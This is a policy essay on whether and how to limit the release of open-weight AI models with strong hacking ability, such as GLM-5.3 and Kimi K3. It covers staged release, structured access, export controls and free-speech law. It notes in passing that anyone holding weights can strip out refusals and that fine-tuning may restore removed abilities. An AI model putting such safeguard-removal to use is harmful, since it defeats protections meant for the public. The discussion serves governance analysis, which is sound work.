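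The same article suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in ExploitBench. K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which did much better on that benchmark. Researchers later used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox.

The weights came out on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement and three days before the two weeks ended on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian IT company noze, which examined the published files. By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads, and other people had published several compressed versions that run on cheaper machines. One set of these had been downloaded another 74,544 times.

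Z.AI kept one control through its licence, which requires any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.AI security review before it sells access to the model. This covers the largest cloud companies, which could offer the model to the most people. It doesn't cover smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves, and Z.AI alone decides what the review involves.

A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has no such condition. Z.AI appears to have released Flash's weights while the full model's were still on hold, and by 2 September people had downloaded Flash nearly five times as often as the full model. The model card compares the full model with seven others but gives no hacking scores for Flash. If Flash has much of the same hacking ability, holding back the full model achieved less than the announcement implied.

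GLM-5.3's improvements also bear on whether GLM-5.2 should have been released. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and made all the improvements through further training. The ExploitBench score more than doubled, and in a separate test of building attacks, the number of tasks completed within two hours rose from 29 to 105. A well-resourced group could have tried to do the same with GLM-5.2's public weights, although it would have needed many training tasks and a great deal of computing power.

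This is a practical reason for judging a model by what others could make of it. But that is difficult to judge. Z.AI reports that the hacking ability grew "faster than we expected", and if the developer didn't foresee the result of its own training, a short test of GLM-5.2 in June might not have revealed it either. The safest response is to leave a wide margin below any red line.

### What two weeks can achieve

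A short delay gives a developer time to test a model. British and American government testers completed a preliminary study of Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI say that K3 launched on Moonshot's own service on 16 July, and that the deadline for publishing the weights was eleven days later, on 27 July. Z.AI's delay was also eleven days, but its stated purpose was safety.

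Testing is useful only if a bad result can stop the release. A developer can still set a release date, as long as it is willing to miss it. Z.AI published early, so it presumably found nothing it thought justified more time.

Two weeks is also enough to train a model to refuse more requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

Eleven days is a very short head start for defenders. Programmers would have had to fix about 221 flaws a day to repair all 2,436 on Z.AI's list before the weights came out. Checking the findings takes time too. In an earlier post, noze notes that the researchers behind CyberGym checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. Installing the repairs then takes longer still.

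AISI found that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so the eleven-day delay adds only 5% to 9% to that gap. The security partners could use the time to protect their own systems or warn the owners of the most important programs, but most other organisations could not. The delay was therefore long enough to find an obvious reason not to publish, but much too short to prepare the wider public for the release.

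### Alternatives to full release

A developer that decides against immediate publication can still give people some of the benefits. Tse and colleagues think the choice is often between ways of releasing a model, which differ mainly in what the developer can still stop.

| Option | Who gets what | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Wider access in steps, ending with the weights | Stop before the last step | Its control ends with the last step |
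| Structured access | Vetted researchers, auditors or security teams use a hosted model | Watch for abuse and end access | The developer chooses who gets in |
| Controlled download | Approved users receive the weights | Choose the recipients | One leak can make the weights public |
| Delay until defences exist | Everyone gets the weights once defenders are ready | Keep waiting | Somebody has to judge when they are ready, and a competitor may publish first |
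| A version without certain abilities | Everyone gets the weights of a safer model | Keep the full model hosted | Fine-tuning may restore the missing abilities |

Z.AI used structured access for eleven days as a step towards full release. OpenAI and Anthropic use it with no planned end, and require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. Their approach suits a model that will stay dangerous for some time. But it is also easy to extend for the wrong reasons, because a company that earns money from restricted access has no commercial reason to end it.

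Controlled download gives researchers much more freedom than a hosted model, since they can alter the weights and work without the developer watching. But it depends on every recipient keeping the weights secure. If a developer gave them to 200 laboratories and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. Meta shared its first Llama model this way, and the weights became public in about a week. Controlled download is therefore a poor choice for a model that would be dangerous if it became public, and is most useful for one whose risk is uncertain but probably modest.

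Waiting for defences ties the release to a condition instead of a date. For example, a developer could hold back the weights until the maintainers of the most widely used programs had repaired the critical flaws that the model found. This fits the purpose of a delay better than a fixed fortnight, but the value of waiting also depends on competitors. Around the start of November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found to be about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. If Z.AI had held back GLM-5.3 until then, defenders would have gained about ten weeks against such attacks, a good deal more than eleven days. Waiting longer would have gained them much less.

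Publishing a version without certain abilities is the only option here that gives everyone the weights while withholding some capabilities. DeepSeek's policy allows the company to remove dangerous capabilities, postpone the release or switch to another version if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). But a developer usually learns that a model is too dangerous after training it, and the methods available then mostly suppress knowledge that fine-tuning can bring back. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data has a more lasting effect, but the developer has to decide to do this before training begins.

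The developer also has to remove the right ability. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits before publishing it, but the model could still break into networks by other means. Removing abilities therefore suits biology better than hacking, because harmful hacking skills overlap with ordinary programming. For hacking, giving defenders a long head start is more realistic.

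## Who could enforce a limit on release

DeepSeek and Z.AI wrote their own rules on releasing models, so they can change those rules, and their competitors can ignore them. A limit that binds every developer has to come from governments. Governments could regulate the publication of weights, the hosting of published models, the use of those models, or the inputs needed to train new ones.

| What the law restricts | Whom it binds | Whom it misses |
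|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers in that country | Developers elsewhere, thieves, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Hosting | Cloud companies and download sites that do business there | Hosts abroad, and people who run the model on their own machines |
| Use | Companies and public bodies that obey the law | Criminals, and everyone outside the country |
| Inputs, such as chips and the outputs of closed models | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers | Developers that already have enough chips, and anyone running a finished model |

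Only a restriction on publishing can stop weights from becoming public. Once a dangerous model is out, restrictions on hosting are the most useful, because most people need a host to run the largest models. Truth on the Market argues that the US government should drop export controls that don't work, but that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act. Hosting rules will become less effective as small models improve, because a criminal who can run a capable model on a laptop doesn't need a host.

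### Bans on use and limits in one country

In July 2026, some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei objects that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ransomware gang that already risks prison for extortion won't give up Kimi K3 to comply with a ban, and a gang in another country may not be breaking any local law by using it. A bank would obey the ban, but it was never likely to use the model for an attack.

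The ban would also have taken a tool away from defenders. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) opposes an outright ban because Chinese open models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in security work. Hugging Face had just used one to investigate a breach of its own systems.

A ban on use could still reduce the supply of new models a little. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue that other companies earn by hosting their models. Without American customers, both would have less to spend on training. But this is a slow and indirect way to make anyone safer, and it would harm American users first.

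A ban on publishing is more direct, but it fails if developers in another country keep releasing models of similar ability. In Raschka's December comparison, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored about 4% higher than the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. An American ban would have left K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, available. A Chinese ban would have been more useful because it would have lowered the best available score by about 4%, but attackers would still have had a strong model in Ergo.

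R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. A ban in one country would mostly do the second. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries. That is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but not against a limit that the main countries adopt together.

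### Amodei's three measures

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He proposed that the US stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests for hacking, biology and alignment before release.

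The chip controls are meant mainly to stop an authoritarian government from overtaking the United States, whether or not it publishes anything. Amodei thinks they also help indirectly against misuse, by slowing the training of models that American law can't reach. China is short of computing power. Cheung and Wang report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result.

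But the same shortage gives Chinese developers a reason to publish. Webster points out that with few chips, they struggle to serve their users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets companies with more chips run the model for users. Cheung and Wang add that developers around the world then improve the model for free, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Chip controls therefore probably make Chinese open models weaker, but may make their developers more eager to release them.

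Mandatory testing would affect release most directly, if someone can block a model that fails. Amodei wants to use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous, rather than have legislators decide in advance. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar view from the other side of the debate, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

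An American testing requirement would not bind a company that publishes from China. The US government could forbid American hosts to offer untested models, but people could still download the weights and run them privately. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part.

Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* says the top AI companies are trying to stop a revolution that would empower the public. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration, who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source did not name the laboratories. Amodei replies that a ban on use would protect US companies from competition, but that this "has never been my goal". He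 also wants closed models to face the same tests as open-weight ones, and welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei's answer is convincing about a ban, but Anthropic still has a commercial interest in other restrictions. Chip controls and action against distillation would both hold back companies that undercut its prices. Even equal tests could favour closed developers, who can rely on filters and monitoring, while an open model has to be safe without them, though that advantage would reflect a real difference in risk. Nvidia, which signed the letter Amodei was answering, has the opposite interest, because chip controls reduce its sales. Since both companies have a stake in the outcome, the measures should be judged on whether they work.

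### What American law allows

US export controls mostly do not cover published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The rule did not apply to models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights.

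The US government could probably try to stop an American company from publishing a particular model. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export licence requirement, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. According to an article in Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of to chips. If the government can treat the use of a hosted model as an export, it should find it easier to treat handing over the weights as one.

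However, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the order as arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds and used export law for a purpose that law was not designed for. The order also came after Anthropic had launched the models, which would have been too late for an open-weight model.

The government has weaker options against Moonshot or Z.AI. In July, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, were "on the table" in response to distillation. Blacklisting would make it harder for American companies to supply Moonshot, and sanctions could stop American hosts from paying it, but neither would remove existing copies of K3.

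A law written for the purpose could replace this improvised approach. Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that would let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but none had become law by early December. Such a law could stop Amazon from publishing a model like Ergo, but it could affect the spread of Kimi only through the American companies that host it or offer it for download.

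### Free speech

An American law against publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. As an article in Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused permission under its export rules, and Bernstein sued. A district court decided that both the paper and the program's source code were speech, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

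People can read source code, so it can explain an idea as well as run a computer, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. The same article argues that nobody has a general right to distribute weights. Another article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expression and so have a claim to be "pure speech". If courts accepted that, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. Preventing a pandemic would surely count as compelling, but a ban covering models with no dangerous abilities would be hard to defend.

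Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They call secrecy rules for AI research a classic prior restraint, and see limits on open release as a form of prior restraint too. If they are right, a government could restrict weights more easily than the papers that explain how to train them. Published methods would then keep spreading even under a strict limit on releasing weights.

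No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. Since 1965, the U.S. Supreme Court has required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves to keep a film banned, and bear the burden of proof there. A regulator of weights could work under similar rules, although it would need enough time to test the model.

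### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats open models more leniently unless they are very capable. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

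This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can classify other models this way. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but K3 is probably above it. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so a model with 104 billion active weights reaches the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used nearly that many for the smaller K2. K3 may not qualify for the exemption anyway, because of the terms its licence sets for large hosting businesses. Like any limit on computation, the threshold will become less effective as methods improve,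 so the Commission may have to identify some dangerous models by their abilities.

The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine matters much less to a company that only posts files from abroad than to one with European customers. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this is impossible once the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues think open-weight models are stretching existing rules to their limits, and the recall power is a clear example.

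### China's two priorities

China's policy matters most for now because its companies publish the most capable open-weight models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Webster interprets the speech as a sign that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and security.

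Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so officials evidently found K3 acceptable. One possible reason is that American models are about six months ahead. If AI produces an unexpected danger, Americans should encounter it first, and Chinese officials would have time to block the next open release. This reasoning is reasonable, but it depends on American companies noticing the danger and disclosing it.

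Chinese legal scholars have proposed firmer limits. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a discussion convened by a division of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities, and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology essential to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

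The government has moved in this direction, though less far. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The Wire China reported that one option was to bar public release. On 16 October, the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export catalogue. CSET explains that the catalogue contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of restricted ones.

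Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation of the draft. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that it would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. How the ministry would treat a model depends on how the company makes it available:

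| How a Chinese company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an export licence |
| Run on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Published as open source | Can get an automatic licence, almost as soon as the company reports it |
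| Already public | Outside the controls |

Installing a model for one foreign bank could therefore be harder than publishing it for the whole world. This makes sense as a way to protect Chinese technology while keeping its developers popular abroad, but not as a way to prevent misuse. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. The ministry's explanation suggests only a small shift so far.

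The shift could grow without a new law. Even an automatic licence requires a company to tell the ministry what it is about to publish, and officials could later stop making the licences automatic. Much also depends on whether officials would count a general model such as GLM-5.3, which is very good at finding flaws, as restricted hacking technology. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the consultation closed on 15 November and that exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules arrive.

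CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reports that the ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That is sensible for protecting trade secrets, but for limiting dangerous abilities it has the same fault as other moving baselines.

### Countries that depend on open models

Most countries have no frontier developer, and their governments would have reason to object if the United States and China agreed to limit the release of weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside those two countries, counts 50 projects to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and another four combine this with training from scratch, so more than half depend on somebody else's weights.

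The June order against Anthropic strengthened their case by showing that the US government could cut off foreign users overnight. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the analyst Saif Khan predicts that much of the world will prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones, at least on the margin. Two days after the order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The city must have started work on it before the order, but the timing illustrates the appeal of a model that nobody can switch off.

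CFG, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically just replaces one dependency with another. A country keeps any weights it has downloaded, but relies on Beijing to allow the next version. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the models to the cheap telecoms equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold abroad, where the profit and influence came from what was built around the equipment. The October draft also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding countries, so access could become a reward for joining.

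The objection is strong against a ban on all open weights but weaker against a limit on the most dangerous models. National projects mainly need good support for local languages and a model they control, and a less capable base model provides both. But if the limit stayed in place for years while models elsewhere improved, these countries would fall further behind in economic and military power because of a rule they had no say in.

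Sharing restricted weights with their governments would answer part of the objection but carry the same risk of a leak as any controlled download. Hosting a model in the country under joint control would be safer, though the country would depend on its partner's consent. Including other governments in the decision about where to set the limit would be a much smaller concession, and it would answer the complaint that two countries had decided for everyone.

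### What an agreement between the United States and China would cover

An agreement would hold only if it covered publication by companies, universities and the government in both countries. It would need a common red line and tests, run with safeguards removed and after fine-tuning. Both governments would have to make cloud companies and download sites refuse to host models that crossed the line, including modified copies of stolen ones. They would also have to persuade other countries with capable developers, such as France, to join.

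An agreement between two governments to limit the release of model weights would be easier to check than a limit on training, because a release is visible to everyone, while inspectors might miss a hidden data centre. Each government could test its own developers' models and share the results, and the other could repeat the tests once the weights were out. Repeating the tests would expose a dishonest result but could not undo the release, so both governments would want notice and some access beforehand. They might not trust each other with that access, because a test that shows how well a model can hack is also useful to an intelligence agency.

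A deal to limit release would let both governments keep their secret models, which should make it more attractive to them. For the same reason, it would do nothing about Amodei's greatest fear, an authoritarian state with the strongest model. China might also ask for access to American chips in return, and Amodei thinks the United States should refuse to sell them.

The American and Chinese governments have not publicly discussed the release of weights. AsiaOne reports that they have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. As Xi arrived in Washington that month, Hedlin wrote that what to do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention". In October, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said it wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading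 and getting out of control, which could include the release of weights.

Biology is probably the best place to start cooperating on limits. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. A pandemic would harm both the United States and China no matter who had published the model, whereas each may hope to gain from being better at hacking than the other.
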